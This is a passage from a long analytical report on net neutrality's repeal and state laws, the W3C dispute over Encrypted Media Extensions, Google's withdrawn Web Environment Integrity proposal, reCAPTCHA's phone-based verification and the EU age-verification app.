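All four FCC votes on the rules split 3–2 by party, and the president's party won each time. The repeal came eleven months after Trump took office in January 2017. Restoring the rules took more than three years after Biden took office in January 2021, because the commission was split two to two until September 2023. Biden's first choice for the fifth seat, the consumer advocate Gigi Sohn, withdrew after a long fight in the Senate. An operator or a hostile senator could therefore delay the rules by delaying one appointment.

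The delay may also have lost supporters a chance to protect the rules from *Loper Bright*, which left earlier rulings in place if they had upheld a specific agency action under *Chevron*. If the commission had restored the rules in 2021 and a court had upheld them by 2023, that ruling would have had some protection. This is speculative, because a Supreme Court already impatient with agencies might have taken the case and struck the rules down itself. The agency's opponents did not need to predict any of this. Supporters had to win every time to keep the rules, but opponents could challenge each new version and wait for more sympathetic judges or a more sympathetic president.

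In the sixteen years after the first order, federal bans on blocking were in force for only about five, from late 2011 to January 2014 and from June 2015 to June 2018. Advocates asked the full Sixth Circuit to rehear the case, without success. In July 2025 the FCC, now led by Brendan Carr, a long-standing opponent of net neutrality, removed the defunct rules from its books without seeking public comment. A month later Free Press and three other groups announced that they would not appeal to the Supreme Court (Broadband Breakfast's *Public Interest Groups Won’t Take Net Neutrality Case to Supreme Court Now*, 2025). Justice Brett Kavanaugh had already written, as an appeals judge, that Congress had not authorised such rules and that they violated the First Amendment. Free Press preferred a narrow defeat to a Supreme Court decision that might also weaken other agencies.

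That choice leaves other appeals courts free to read the statute differently if a future commission tries again. But a new FCC majority would no longer be enough to restore the rules, since judges would decide for themselves which category broadband belongs in. Only an act of Congress could dependably establish national rules, and several bills to do so have failed since 2019. Operators would likewise need an act of Congress to forbid net neutrality everywhere.

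### What survived in the states

In *Mozilla v. FCC*, the court reasoned that an agency without power to regulate broadband also lacks power to stop states from regulating it. The Congressional Research Service therefore thinks it unlikely that the FCC could override state net neutrality laws while broadband remains an information service, the classification the operators won.

Seven states and Puerto Rico adopted their own net neutrality policies after the 2017 repeal, according to Associated Press' *California's net neutrality law springs to life*. California's law, signed in September 2018, went furthest. Verizon had slowed a fire department's data connection during a record wildfire, and the dispute over this helped the bill through the legislature that summer, Community Networks reports. Verizon called the slowdown a customer-service mistake unrelated to net neutrality, and it did result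 from the limits of a data plan rather than from discrimination between websites. The Justice Department sued California within hours of the signing, then dropped the case in February 2021 after Biden took office. The state began enforcing the law that March, and in 2022 a federal appeals court refused the operators' request to block it.

AT&T provides the clearest evidence that the law changed a company's behaviour. In March 2021 it stopped exempting certain video services from its mobile customers' data limits nationwide, and blamed California. Barbara van Schewick, a Stanford law professor who supports net neutrality, told Ars Technica (*ISPs fear wave of state laws after New York's $15 broadband mandate*) that the law requires nothing outside California and that operators can follow different policies in different states. AT&T chose to apply one policy everywhere, so the law's effect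 outside California depended on what was convenient for the company. Many customers had liked the exemption, although it favoured AT&T's own video service over its rivals.

There is less evidence about blocking and fast lanes. Paid priority for websites has not become an ordinary product in the United States since the repeal. Advocates can credit the state laws and the threat of new federal rules, and operators can say they never meant to sell it. The evidence does not show which explanation is right, partly because California's law was enforceable for most of the period.

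In November 2025 the Trump administration restricted state laws without going through the FCC. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, distributes money from a 2021 programme to extend broadband to places that lack it. It added Condition 50, which bars a state from enforcing net neutrality or price rules against any company that receives the money. The stated reason is to protect the financial viability of the new networks, which repeats the operators' argument about investment. According to NTIA's *BEAD Subgrantees* (2026), the condition covers the company's whole business in the state, as well as its affiliates, and not only the subsidised lines. It lasts as long as the grant is active or the federal government keeps an interest in the project. Dayen's *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (2026)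 puts this at 14 years. NTIA could add the condition without inviting public comment because its grants are exempt from the law that requires federal agencies to do so.

California stood to receive about $1.4 billion to connect 270,000 homes and businesses. Most of the money would go to Comcast, AT&T, Verizon, Amazon and SpaceX, so the condition would exempt several of the largest operators from the state's law. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group campaigning against the condition, estimated that accepting it would cost Californians between $5 billion and $16 billion in existing benefits by 2040, although most of those benefits come from measures such as low-income plans. EFF's Trendacosta and Liu (2026), in *California*, urged residents to tell Governor Gavin Newsom to reject the condition before taking the money. By mid-September, state regulators had cleared the way for acceptance, Johnson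 (2026) reported in *California is poised to get $1.4 billion for broadband*, and advocates wanted Newsom to consider a lawsuit first.

On 3 November 2026 California became the last state to accept its share. It also sent the Commerce Department a letter calling the terms vague and insisting that they did not override state law. *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported the letter two days later and said the administration was giving the objection little weight. The letter went partway towards what campaigners had asked for, but it does not remove the state's main difficulty. NTIA requires every state to copy the promise word for word into its contract with each funded company, and tells companies to report any state that changes it. Leaving the promise out would put California's grant at risk, but including it would let Comcast or AT&T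 cite the contract when the state next tries to enforce its net neutrality law against them.

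## Two fights over browser standards: encrypted media and Web Environment Integrity

Browser features are harder to reverse than net neutrality rules, which a new FCC majority can repeal with three votes. Websites come to depend on a feature, so its opponents have to act before it spreads. Campaigners have fought two features designed to let websites rely on a component of the visitor's device that the visitor could not alter. Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), a standard for playing copy-protected video, became an official W3C Recommendation in 2017 despite years of objections from EFF and others. Web Environment Integrity (WEI) would have let websites check the software on a visitor's device, but Google withdrew it in 2023, within four months of the first large protests.

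### How EME plays a film

Studios usually require streaming services that license their films to use digital rights management (DRM), software that encrypts a video and limits who can play it and how. Browsers once had no built-in DRM, so viewers had to install plug-ins such as Adobe's Flash or Microsoft's Silverlight, which brought their own security flaws. Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) lets a web page instead use a content decryption module (CDM), a closed-source program that comes with the browser or device. Google, Microsoft and Apple each make one.

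1. The browser begins to load a film and finds that it is encrypted.
2. The page passes the details to the CDM, which produces a request for the key.
3. The page sends this request to the streaming company's licence server.
4. The server checks the viewer's subscription and returns a licence with the key inside, in a form that only the CDM can read.
5. The CDM decrypts the film, and the device displays it.

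The web page passes messages between the browser's content decryption module (CDM) and the licence server but never sees the key. Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) standardises the page's side of this exchange and leaves the CDM's design to its maker, so W3C could say it had neither created DRM nor required it. The only decryption system that every browser with EME must support is Clear Key, in which the page handles the key openly. A browser that supported only Clear Key could not play a studio's film.

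### The case for EME

Hundreds of millions of people were already watching protected video on the web, and W3C (2017) argued that they should be able to do so safely. Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor and then W3C's Director, found it understandable that companies with huge production costs would not release their work unprotected. If browsers didn't support protected video, people would watch it through plug-ins or downloaded apps, and he thought a browser was safer because it could limit what the decryption software did. In his July 2017 decision, quoted by InfoQ (2017), he called EME better for users than other platforms on security, privacy and accessibility.

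W3C said developers could build a video page once and expect it to work in many browsers. Netflix expected better battery life and reliability. Support was also voluntary, and a browser without Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) would still play unencrypted video. The case for EME assumes that studios would have demanded DRM whatever W3C did. They had demanded it in the plug-in era, and no major studio had offered to stop.

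### The promise not to sue

EFF at first objected to the whole project, which W3C had taken on by 2013. When that failed, it looked for a compromise over Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which makes it illegal in the United States to break DRM, even without infringing copyright. A researcher who takes a CDM apart to look for security flaws therefore risks a lawsuit.

EFF offered to stop opposing EME if W3C's members promised not to use anti-circumvention laws over it unless they also had some other legal claim. Under that promise, a studio could still sue someone who cracked a film and sold copies, because selling copies is infringement. It could not sue a researcher who cracked the film to report a flaw, or an archivist who wanted to preserve it. W3C already had a policy that restrained members from enforcing patents against people who implemented its standards, and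 EFF wanted to extend that policy to anti-circumvention claims.

Studios had reasons to refuse. A published method of breaking a CDM helps pirates as well as researchers. The person who publishes it may never copy a film, so a company that had given up its DRM claims might have nobody to sue until copies were circulating.

W3C's leaders rejected the promise. EFF says they instead offered a discussion group that could not bind anyone and would not report until long after EME was finished. The promise's supporters tried to use their votes in 2016, when the working group needed a new charter. According to an EFF account that W3C quoted in a reply, enough members backed the promise to prevent renewal, but W3C's executives ended the talks after 90 days and extended the charter until September. In response to complaints about secrecy, W3C said that the group did its technical work in public and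 that members' representatives needed confidential discussions to be frank.

The two sides also focused on different problems for disabled viewers. W3C tested EME and found that it did not block captions, transcripts or audio description supplied by the publisher. EFF was thinking of films that lacked these features, and of people who might write software to add them automatically. Such software would need access to the decrypted video, and its developers could face the same lawsuits as the security researchers.

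### The vote of 2017

Berners-Lee overruled all the members' objections on 6 July 2017. EFF appealed on the ground that W3C had never asked its members about the promise, and described this as the first appeal against the Director in the organisation's history. The members voted on his decision until the middle of September:

| Vote | Members | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| For publishing EME | 108 | 58.4% |
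| Against | 57 | 30.8% |
| Abstained | 20 | 10.8% |

Fewer than half of W3C's more than 400 members took part, and the 108 supporters made up about a quarter of the membership. Opponents still lost clearly, since they would have had only 77 votes even if every abstaining member had joined them. Members voted only on whether to uphold the Director's decision, so the result does not show how many wanted the promise. A member could have wanted both EME and the promise.

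W3C kept the individual votes secret, which Techdirt attacked in *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved In Secret* (2017). Members could still state their own positions. The Ethereum Foundation, which develops the Ethereum blockchain, published its formal objection in August in *Statement Objecting To EME as a W3C Recommendation* (Pitts, 2017). EFF said many representatives had told it privately that EME was a terrible idea and that they wished their employers were on the other side. Because the votes are secret, no one can check that claim against them, and people often soften their views when they talk to a campaigner.

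W3C published the standard on 18 September, and EFF resigned from the organisation the same day. In its resignation letter, EFF said that browsers used by billions of people would now contain code that researchers could not legally examine.

### Why the browser makers were already committed

The vote came too late to affect what browsers did. When W3C published the standard, it described EME as already widely adopted and credited work by companies including Google, Microsoft, Apple, Mozilla and Netflix. Streaming Media's *W3C Announces Publication of EME as a "Recommendation or Web Standard"* called the news "not particularly notable, at least commercially". Slashdot's *HTML5 DRM Standard Is a Go* repeats Ars Technica's point that Google, Microsoft and Apple all made browsers and sold or streamed video. If they had rejected EME, they would have been refusing a feature that their own services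 used.

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, had no streaming business and disliked DRM. It still announced in 2014 that Firefox would support EME, because it feared that people who couldn't watch Netflix would switch to another browser.

The opponents therefore had no implementer that would refuse EME on their behalf. If they had won the vote, W3C would have declined to endorse a feature that people already used every day. EFF's compromise was more useful than a rejection because W3C's members included the CDM makers and several of the companies most likely to sue. But those companies would have had to agree to it, and W3C had little leverage over them once EME was in their products.

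EME counts as neither blocked nor reshaped. The final text includes security and privacy sections with guidance for browser makers on limiting tracking and attacks, but W3C attributes these sections to wide review during drafting, and they did nothing for the researchers EFF wanted to protect.

### How WEI would have checked a device

A browser normally describes itself to the websites it visits, for example as Chrome on a Google Pixel 4. The owner can change this description, and some people use privacy tools that send a plausible but false one to avoid tracking. EFF's *WEI?* explains that remote attestation takes away that option. Most modern phones and computers contain a protected chip, or a protected part of one, that monitors the software and holds a signing key the owner cannot reach. It can use the key to sign a statement about the device's hardware and software, and the signature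 becomes invalid if the owner edits the statement.

In April 2023 four Google engineers proposed to let websites ask for such statements. Wiser, Benko and colleagues (2023), in *Web Environment Integrity Explainer*, described the exchange:

1. A web page asks for an attestation and supplies details of the visitor's current request, such as a session number. The browser turns these details and the site's name into a short code.
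2. The code goes to an attester, a third party that can judge the device. This would usually be the supplier of the operating system, such as Google on Android.
3. The attester examines the device and signs a token that contains the attester's name, a verdict on whether the device is trustworthy, and the code.
4. The page sends the token to the website's server.
5. The server checks that it trusts the attester, that the signature is valid and recent, and that the code matches the request. Then it decides how to treat the visitor.

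The code stops an attacker from collecting tokens on one honest phone and using them elsewhere. If a token made for session 678 arrives with a request from session 679, the codes do not match and the site can reject it.

The engineers had not decided whether the token should also name the browser or help a site limit how many requests one device could make. They ruled out a unique identifier for each device.

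### Google's reasons

Websites already try to tell people from bots, and their methods are bad for privacy. A common one is fingerprinting, in which a site collects details such as screen size and installed fonts until the combination is almost unique. Companies can also use the fingerprint to follow a person from site to site. Google hoped that a signed verdict revealing very little would make fingerprinting unnecessary. Wiser (2023) announced the work to Chromium's developers on 8 May in *Intent to Prototype*, calling it a way to fight abuse while protecting privacy. Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge, Brave and Vivaldi are all built on Chromium's open-source code.

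The explainer listed several kinds of abuse:

- **Advertising fraud.** Advertisers pay for people to see their ads, and bots waste the money that keeps sites free to read.
- **Fake popularity.** Networks of bots promote products or news stories on social media.
- **Cheating.** Players of web games use altered software that breaks the rules.
- **Theft.** Criminals imitate banking software, guess passwords in bulk and create large numbers of accounts.

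Wiser also mentioned people who lose concert tickets to automated buyers. Tom Jones, who worked on digital wallets, warned in Wiser's thread that services that need to trust the customer's software would move from browsers to apps if browsers gave them no way to do so. Apps on Android and Apple phones could already use attestation, so a website that wanted it had a reason to push visitors into an app.

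EFF accepted that there was "arguably some truth" in these claims, but thought the benefits went first to website owners and reached users only if the owners passed them on. The technology also had two weaknesses. Rick Byers, a senior Chromium developer at Google, pointed out that a bot could operate the screen, keyboard and mouse of even a genuine device. Lauren Liberda, an Android user who opposed the plan, noted that people already sold solved "I'm not a robot" tests for at most €2.80 a thousand, and expected them to sell attestation tokens too, at a higher price. If so, attestation would make fraud more expensive without ending it, which might still be worthwhile.

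Sites might also have kept fingerprinting. At a W3C meeting in September 2023, Martin Thomson of Mozilla doubted that anyone could persuade them to stop, and said that extra information would only improve their fingerprints (W3C, *Fighting Fraud without Fingerprinting*, 2023). At the same meeting, a member of Google's ad-fraud team said fingerprints work because attackers cannot easily find out which combinations of details are normal. A site that valued that secrecy would have had reason to use fingerprinting alongside Web Environment Integrity.

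### The safeguards

The engineers acknowledged that websites might use the tokens to turn away browsers or operating systems they disliked. Attesters would have to serve all browsers that met certain basic requirements on the same terms. To prevent tracking, browsers would keep each website's tokens separate, and users could reset them.

The most important protection was the "holdback". On a small share of visits, devices that could provide a token would act as if they could not. Google's developers mentioned 5 or 10 per cent as examples. Suppose a site has a million visitors, made up of 900,000 people on approved devices and 100,000 bots that can't get a token. Without a holdback, the site could block everyone who lacked a token and lose only bots. With a 5 per cent holdback, 45,000 of the people would also arrive without tokens, and the site would lose them if it did the same. This would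 protect people whose unusual browsers or devices couldn't get a token, because the site couldn't tell them apart from the 45,000.

A holdback would also protect bots, so companies that sell fraud detection disliked the idea. Wiser told Byers that such companies had already said a holdback would reduce the value of WEI. The explainer said only that Google was "evaluating" one, and described important uses that needed a verdict every time.

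EFF expected websites to accept losing a few visitors, or to tell them to reset their browsers until they got a token. It also saw a conflict of interest, because Google sells advertising and would set the holdback percentage. A small holdback would let Google certify more clicks as human and charge more for them, while a large one would mainly help rival browsers.

Philipp Pfeiffenberger, one of the four engineers, conceded much of this at the September meeting. According to the minutes, the holdback "didn't go far enough" because neither the browser nor the user had an incentive to maintain it. A user who lost access to a site because of the holdback would want to switch it off.

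### Rival browsers, modified phones and ad blockers

New browsers have always had to work with sites built for older ones, often by claiming to be a popular browser. Yoav Weiss, who also worked on Chromium at Google, thought the riskiest part of WEI was a field that might be added to name the browser, since it would stop smaller Chromium browsers from identifying themselves as Chrome. Even without that field, the attester would still have decided which devices and software were trustworthy, and a new operating system would have had to win its approval or find another attester that websites trusted.

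An owner can "root" an Android phone to get full control over it, for example to install a different system or block connections to advertisers. Android's existing attestation service for apps treats rooted phones as suspect. Liberda wrote that on her rooted phone the McDonald's app would not start, Snapchat would not let her log in and her banking apps withheld some features. Critics expected websites to treat such phones the same way if WEI went ahead. This was the best-supported objection because a very similar system had already had this effect.

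The objection about ad blockers rested on a prediction about how publishers would use WEI. Most ad blockers are browser extensions, and the explainer said that WEI would not interfere with extensions or prevent a modified browser from asking for a token. Chris Palmer, who had recently left the Chrome team, replied that publishers would start to reject any browser that allowed extensions. He thought they might get away with it because Chrome on phones already had no extensions. He also expected opponents of extensions inside Google to use WEI to argue against adding them to the phone version. The design did not require publishers to reject these browsers, but it would let them do so if the token named the browser, and publishers that depend on advertising had an obvious motive.

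Disabled people had a further reason to worry about systems that treat automation as a sign of fraud. When someone at the September meeting asked about assistive technology such as screen readers, Pfeiffenberger said that protecting it was critical, but that it was also the first way to automate a browser.

### From announcement to withdrawal

A handful of people raised the main objections within days of Wiser's message. On 12 May a participant cited RFC 8890, the guidance that internet engineers should put end users first, and asked whether WEI complied with it. Wiser answered that he shared the concern. Byers asked what would happen to someone who wanted to build a browser from the source code. The discussion then stopped for two months while the team worked on the holdback.

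A far larger audience found the proposal in mid-July. People filled its page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with hostile comments, and some threatened the engineers or published their personal details. The team closed the page to comments. Code for the feature was already appearing in Chromium, disabled by default, and critics took the code as proof that Google had already decided. A Chromium developer replied that the project always built prototypes this way and abandoned some of them.

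Other browser makers objected publicly, as Hale, in *New Google Chrome browser security plan slammed by experts*, reported:

- **Mozilla** opposed the proposal. Its stated principle was that no single party should decide which devices, operating systems and browsers can reach the web.
- **Brave**, a privacy-focused browser built on Chromium, would leave WEI out, according to its chief executive, Brendan Eich.
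- **Vivaldi**, another Chromium browser, published a post by its developer Julien Picalausa, who called the plan "toxic" and "dangerous" and expected European regulators to take an interest.

Apple said nothing. Google told Hale that it had paused the work.

Criticism also came from people with standing in the Chromium project. Palmer asked his former colleagues to retract the proposal, and Alex Russell of Microsoft asked whether it would strengthen the two companies that dominate mobile computing. Russell and Byers both belonged to the API owners, a small group whose approval a new Chromium feature needs before even a limited public trial. On 28 July Byers wrote that the proposal was "not something I'd personally approve" in its current state.

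In September Pfeiffenberger told the W3C meeting that Google had stopped exploring WEI on the web, and that it was critical not to ship anything that required particular browsers. Nick Doty of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who is thanked in the explainer for his comments on an early version, pointed out that people had raised these concerns before the protest. Wiser announced the withdrawal on 2 November. Google archived the proposal and removed the code from Chromium.

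Byers thanked him and said the developers had designed Chromium's process to be "safe to fail", because he thought hard problems needed public experiments that might not succeed. That describes what happened fairly well, since Google published the idea before it had a full specification, heard the objections and dropped it before any website depended on it. But critics had made the same objections in May, and the team had carried on until the protest.

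### The version for apps

Google kept a narrower version of the proposal. Many Android apps show web pages through a component called WebView, which lets the app's developer watch or change what happens on the page. A dishonest developer can use this to alter a video and defraud viewers, or to disguise where the video comes from. The Android Developers Blog post *Increasing trust for embedded media* (2023) announced a trial of the WebView Media Integrity API, which would tell the media's supplier whether the app and device were trustworthy. Google said it had no plans to offer the API outside WebView or for anything except embedded media such as video and audio.

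The WebView Media Integrity API shipped, and the Android Developers documentation page *WebViewMediaIntegrityApiStatusConfig* shows that it is on by default and gives the website the app's name. The app's developer can withhold the name or turn the feature off, but the page lists no equivalent setting for the phone's owner.

WEI's first announcement had named mobile Chrome and WebView as the initial targets, and the explainer had said that WebView raised fewer worries about excluding rivals. Google therefore kept the WebView part, which critics had attacked least. The proposal counts as blocked because no browser ever offered WEI to websites, but in 2026 Google added a check to reCAPTCHA, its bot test, that raised similar objections.

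### Apple had already done it

Apple had released a system of the same kind a year earlier, and few people had complained. HTTP Toolkit's *Apple already shipped attestation on the web, and we barely noticed* explains how Private Access Tokens work in Safari, Apple's browser:

1. A website that doubts a visitor refuses the request and sends a challenge.
2. Safari passes part of the challenge to Apple, along with details of the device that the operating system has verified.
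3. Apple checks the device and works with an issuer that the website trusts, such as the network companies Cloudflare and Fastly, to produce a signed token.
4. Safari repeats the request with the token, and the website can let the visitor in without a puzzle.

| | Private Access Tokens | WEI |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the device | Apple | An attester, such as Google on Android |
| What the site learns | The device passed | The attester's name, its verdict and possibly the browser's name |
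| Whether sites can help correct mistakes | No | Yes, as planned |
| Browser's share of use in 2023 | Safari, about 20% | Chrome, more than 60% |
| Where outsiders could comment | At the IETF, on the underlying protocol | On GitHub and Chromium's public mailing list, on the proposal itself |

Apple's tokens are better for privacy because they reveal less. Google decided against using them because sites could not report errors back to the attester, and it thought a system would weaken over time if only attackers could learn from their mistakes. But in both systems, a company decides which devices are acceptable and websites act on its decision, which is what critics of WEI disliked most.

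Market share explains much of the difference in reaction. A site that admitted only visitors with Apple's tokens would turn away about four-fifths of its audience. HTTP Toolkit estimated that Apple and Chromium browsers together could provide tokens for about 90 per cent of visitors, so a site that required them would lose only a tenth. The estimate assumes attestation on every kind of computer, but Google planned to start with Android, so the danger was further off than the figure suggests. Russell thought Safari's share understated Apple's power because its customers have more money, and he put their share of revenue at 89 per cent without giving a source. Even so, a site that accepted only Apple's tokens would have lost everyone using Android and Windows.

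Apple's system also reached the public in a less alarming form. Engineers developed the underlying protocol, Privacy Pass, at the IETF, where anyone could comment, but Apple presented its customers with a finished feature that spared them CAPTCHAs. Google published a rough draft in which the section on excluding rivals was still a list of open questions. Daniel Shumway, a participant in the thread, called the extra suspicion of Google useful because it made people examine proposals they might otherwise have missed. He wanted them to examine Apple's tokens just as closely.

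Four years after Apple released its token system, Mozilla (2026) published criticisms of it alongside a rival design called PACT. Mozilla praised the way Apple's tokens hide a person's browsing history, and said they had shown that sites could control abuse by limiting each visitor's requests. But it objected that a person must own a device that the manufacturer controls, so wide use would tie web access to expensive hardware from a few companies. It also noted that the privacy protection fails if the company that checks the device and the token issuer share information.

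### Why one campaign lost and the other succeeded

The quality of the campaigns does not explain the difference. EFF spent years on EME, worked within W3C's procedures, offered a compromise and won the support of 57 members. The protest against WEI lasted a few months, and some of it was abusive enough that Byers advised the team to ignore whole forums.

The proposals differed in who wanted them. Netflix and the studios could withhold films from any browser without EME, and viewers would have blamed the browser. Fraud-detection companies and advertisers wanted WEI to give them better evidence about visitors, but no large group of users was waiting for a feature that depended on it. Mozilla therefore risked losing users if it opposed EME, but not if it opposed WEI.

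EME was also in the main browsers before the final vote, whereas WEI was an unfinished prototype in one project. Mozilla's opposition could not stop Google from shipping WEI to most of the world's browsers, and Brave could only remove it from its own copy. Only a refusal from inside Chromium could stop it, and that came on 28 July. Byers said that any change would come from respectful comments and not from intimidation, which was reasonable because he did not want to reward threats. The dates suggest that the wider protest mattered too, because the same arguments had been on the list since May and the project paused only after thousands of people had seen it. The protest probably brought in the former colleagues and rival browser makers whose criticism the API owners took seriously.

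Google may have had other motives. It was facing antitrust cases in 2023, and one participant in the thread raised that history, but Google's engineers did not discuss it. They did say that the feedback had changed their minds, and the feature they gave up would have helped the company's advertising business. The link between protest and outcome is therefore better documented here than for Goodmail, which closed years later for commercial reasons.

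## How blocked proposals come back

Stopping a proposal rarely removes the demand behind it, so the sponsor, or someone else with the same problem, has a reason to try again. Google withdrew Web Environment Integrity (WEI) in November 2023, but websites still wanted a way to tell people from bots. In April 2026, Google launched a test that examines the visitor's phone instead of the browser.

When a blocked proposal returns, it has usually changed. After Clipper, the Clinton administration pursued key escrow through export licensing and now justified it as a way to help companies that had lost their own keys. Google narrowed WEI to video and audio inside Android apps. A company can also turn a rejected standard into a product that needs hardly anyone's agreement, as Google did with reCAPTCHA.

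### A test that needs an approved phone

reCAPTCHA is the widely used test that asks visitors to find the traffic lights in a grid of pictures. On 22 April 2026 Google made it part of a larger anti-fraud service, Google Cloud Fraud Defense, and added a challenge called reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification. A website can use the challenge when a visitor looks suspicious. Google Cloud's instructions set out the steps:

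1. The website shows a QR code, a square barcode that a phone camera can read.
2. The visitor scans it with a phone.
3. An Android phone opens verification software that is already installed, and the visitor presses "Confirm verification". An iPhone opens an App Clip, a small program that runs without installation.
4. The phone performs the check in its trusted execution environment, the protected part of its processor.
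5. The visitor presses "Done" and returns to the website.

Someone who is already browsing on a phone gets a button in place of the code.

An Android phone passes only if it has a recent version of Google Play Services, closed-source software that Google supplies to licensed manufacturers. Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026) pointed out on 7 May that this excludes phones whose owners have installed an operating system without Google's software. The best known of these systems is GrapheneOS, a version of Android built for privacy and security. Its users can install Play Services in a restricted compartment, and its developers said in May that the check would then work, but many users chose GrapheneOS to avoid Google's software. Very old iPhones also fail (Google's pages are inconsistent on whether the minimum is iOS 15 or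 16), and people without a smartphone cannot take the test.

The test works on desktop computers because the computer only has to display a picture, whereas WEI would have examined the device used to visit the site. Under the new scheme, someone using Linux on a ten-year-old laptop can be asked for an approved phone like everyone else.

Google also needed far fewer people to agree. WEI would have changed the browser, so Chromium's API owners could refuse it. reCAPTCHA needs no browser change, because website owners add the script to their own pages and every browser can already show a QR code. Google's own software does the checking on Android, but on iPhones Google depends on Apple to accept its app. Apart from Apple, only the websites can refuse, and they are the customers who want to keep bots out.

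Kushnir (2026), in *Google Cloud Fraud Defence is just WEI repackaged*, correctly complained that Google had to defend WEI in public but had "no process to respond to" with Fraud Defence. He works on a competing test, Private Captcha, and his history is unreliable. He says Google withdrew WEI after three weeks, but it took about six months.

### Google's reasons

Google expects AI agents to do much of people's shopping and form-filling, and expects criminals to use the same tools. In the announcement *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*, product manager Zhen (2026) mentions agents hijacked by attackers and fake identities mass-produced with AI. The service is meant to let websites admit the agents they want and ask for a human when an agent's behaviour looks fraudulent. For a risky order, for example, the buyer would have to scan a code before completing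 the purchase (heise online, *Instead of picture puzzles*).

The picture puzzles have become weaker. Google Cloud admits that automated software and "click farms", where people solve puzzles for pay, can get past them. A developer quoted in InfoQ's *Google Introduces Cloud Fraud Defense as Successor to reCAPTCHA* (2026) argued that fixed puzzles can no longer reliably separate a human from an AI program. Zhen says the service will approve most visitors in the background, so they should never see a challenge.

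Zhen also said the QR code would make automated fraud "economically unviable". Kushnir replied that a fraudster could point a cheap Android phone, costing about $30, at a screen. If one such phone passed 50 tests a day for a year, it would cost about $1.64 per thousand tests. That is less than the €2.80 that an opponent of WEI quoted in 2023 for a thousand puzzles solved by people. At five tests a day, the phone would cost over $16 per thousand. The deterrent therefore depends mainly on how many tests Google lets each phone pass.

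To enforce a limit, Google has to recognise the phone each time, which reduces the visitor's privacy unless the design hides their identity, as Apple's tokens do. Kushnir warned that Google could build a record of which device visited which site. InfoQ reports that Google changed its terms earlier in 2026 so that each website, rather than Google, decides how to use the data reCAPTCHA collects. That restricts Google's legal right to use the data, but Google still receives it.

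### The objections

In a May thread, GrapheneOS's developers argued that Google could use reCAPTCHA to require an approved phone to use much of the web, as Android Authority's *GrapheneOS says Google is making life harder for rival operating systems* (2026) reported. They wanted services to stop choosing people's hardware and software for them. Their best evidence is their claim that Play Integrity, Google's existing device check for apps, accepts phones that have had no security updates for ten years but rejects GrapheneOS. If that is true, Play Integrity is a poor test of a phone's security.

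The argument applies less clearly to reCAPTCHA. Kushnir wrote that the QR challenge requires a Play Integrity verdict that GrapheneOS cannot obtain, but Google's instructions do not mention Play Integrity. GrapheneOS's developers, who had good reason to complain of a block, said their system could pass the challenge once the user installed Play Services, though they feared what Google might require later.

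EFF, which had fought WEI, joined the criticism on 9 July. Doctorow (2026), in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, noted that engineers call a browser a "user agent" because it acts for its user. He also revived the ad-blocker objection to WEI, but that danger is smaller here. The QR check examines a phone, which may not be the device displaying the page, so it reveals little about an ad blocker on a laptop. EFF has a stronger, narrower complaint that the scheme will make it easier for apps and websites to reject people who run an independent version of Android, many of whom chose it to block trackers.

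Google Wallet already shows how such a rejection affects users. In late November 2026 GrapheneOS's developers accused Google of using flawed security checks to keep rival operating systems out of the payment app. They listed other ways to pay by phone in Europe, Australia, Japan and Latin America. Keverenge (2026) reports in *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives* that North America, where about 35 per cent of GrapheneOS's users live, has few alternatives.

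### What Google has changed

In March 2026 Google's support page said that visitors "must use a compatible mobile device" to complete the verification. By August Google had added a notice above that sentence, describing the challenge as experimental and saying that people who cannot complete it can press a button for a picture or sound puzzle instead. A GrapheneOS user or a person without a smartphone should therefore still be able to get through for now.

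Access for websites is also limited. Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes* listed the QR challenge on 24 July as a preview, meaning it is not fully released. According to Google Cloud's *Configure challenge policies*, a website must ask Google to add it to an allowlist before using the challenge; otherwise, the default is picture puzzles. The same page explains how to exempt a particular AI agent from all challenges, using Google's own agent as the example.

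Google did not say in the notice why it had added it. The notice appeared after the complaints and addressed the most serious one, but companies often label new features experimental and test them with a few customers first, so the evidence is too weak to say that the campaign reshaped the proposal.

The alternative puzzles may not last. Google introduced the QR code because bots can solve picture and sound puzzles, but a bot can also press the button that brings those puzzles back. WEI's holdback had the same weakness. Google is also testing a check that does not depend on an approved phone. *Google wants you to prove you're human* (McNeal, 2026) reported in July that the visitor waves or makes another gesture at a webcam, and Google's software looks for signs of a real hand. Many people will dislike showing a camera their hand to read a page, although this test also falls back on picture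 and sound puzzles.

### Europe's age-verification app

Governments have brought in device checks through age verification. The European Commission has been developing an app that lets people prove to a website that they are over a certain age without giving their name or date of birth. The app is meant to protect children, a goal that wins more public sympathy than preventing advertising fraud. Member states can adapt it.

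Its designers have to prevent sharing. If proof of age were an ordinary file, one adult could send copies to a thousand teenagers. The app therefore ties each proof to a key in the phone's protected hardware:

1. The phone creates a private key inside a protected chip, which never releases it.
2. The hardware signs a report confirming this. On Android, the signature traces back to a certificate held by Google, as Android Developers' *Implement hardware-backed attestation for digital credentials* describes.
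3. The organisation that issues the proof of age checks the report and links the proof to that key.
4. When a website asks for the visitor's age, the phone signs its answer with the key. A copy on another phone is useless because the key is missing.

Critics first objected to plans for a further check, in which Google's Play Integrity and Apple's App Attest would verify the app and the whole device. One critic, quoted in *Attestation News* (Tsai, 2026), urged the project to drop the idea because it would deepen Europe's dependence on American companies. The privacy-forum thread *EU age verification app to ban any Android system not licensed* warned that the check would shut out versions of Android that Google had not licensed and require people to download the app through a Google account. It asked readers to support a complaint by Daniel Micay, GrapheneOS's founder.

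In the summer of 2026, a user asked the EU Age Verification Project to stop tying proofs to particular hardware. A maintainer refused, calling the hardware requirement "not an implementation detail we can simply drop", but invited other designs and promised a security review. The requirement is meant to make proofs hard to copy, clone or use in an altered app. Linuxiac's *EU Age Verification Project Mandates Hardware-Bound Attestation* noted that the design requires protected key storage where a phone has it, but leaves Play Integrity, App Attest and checks for modified phones to whoever launches a national version.

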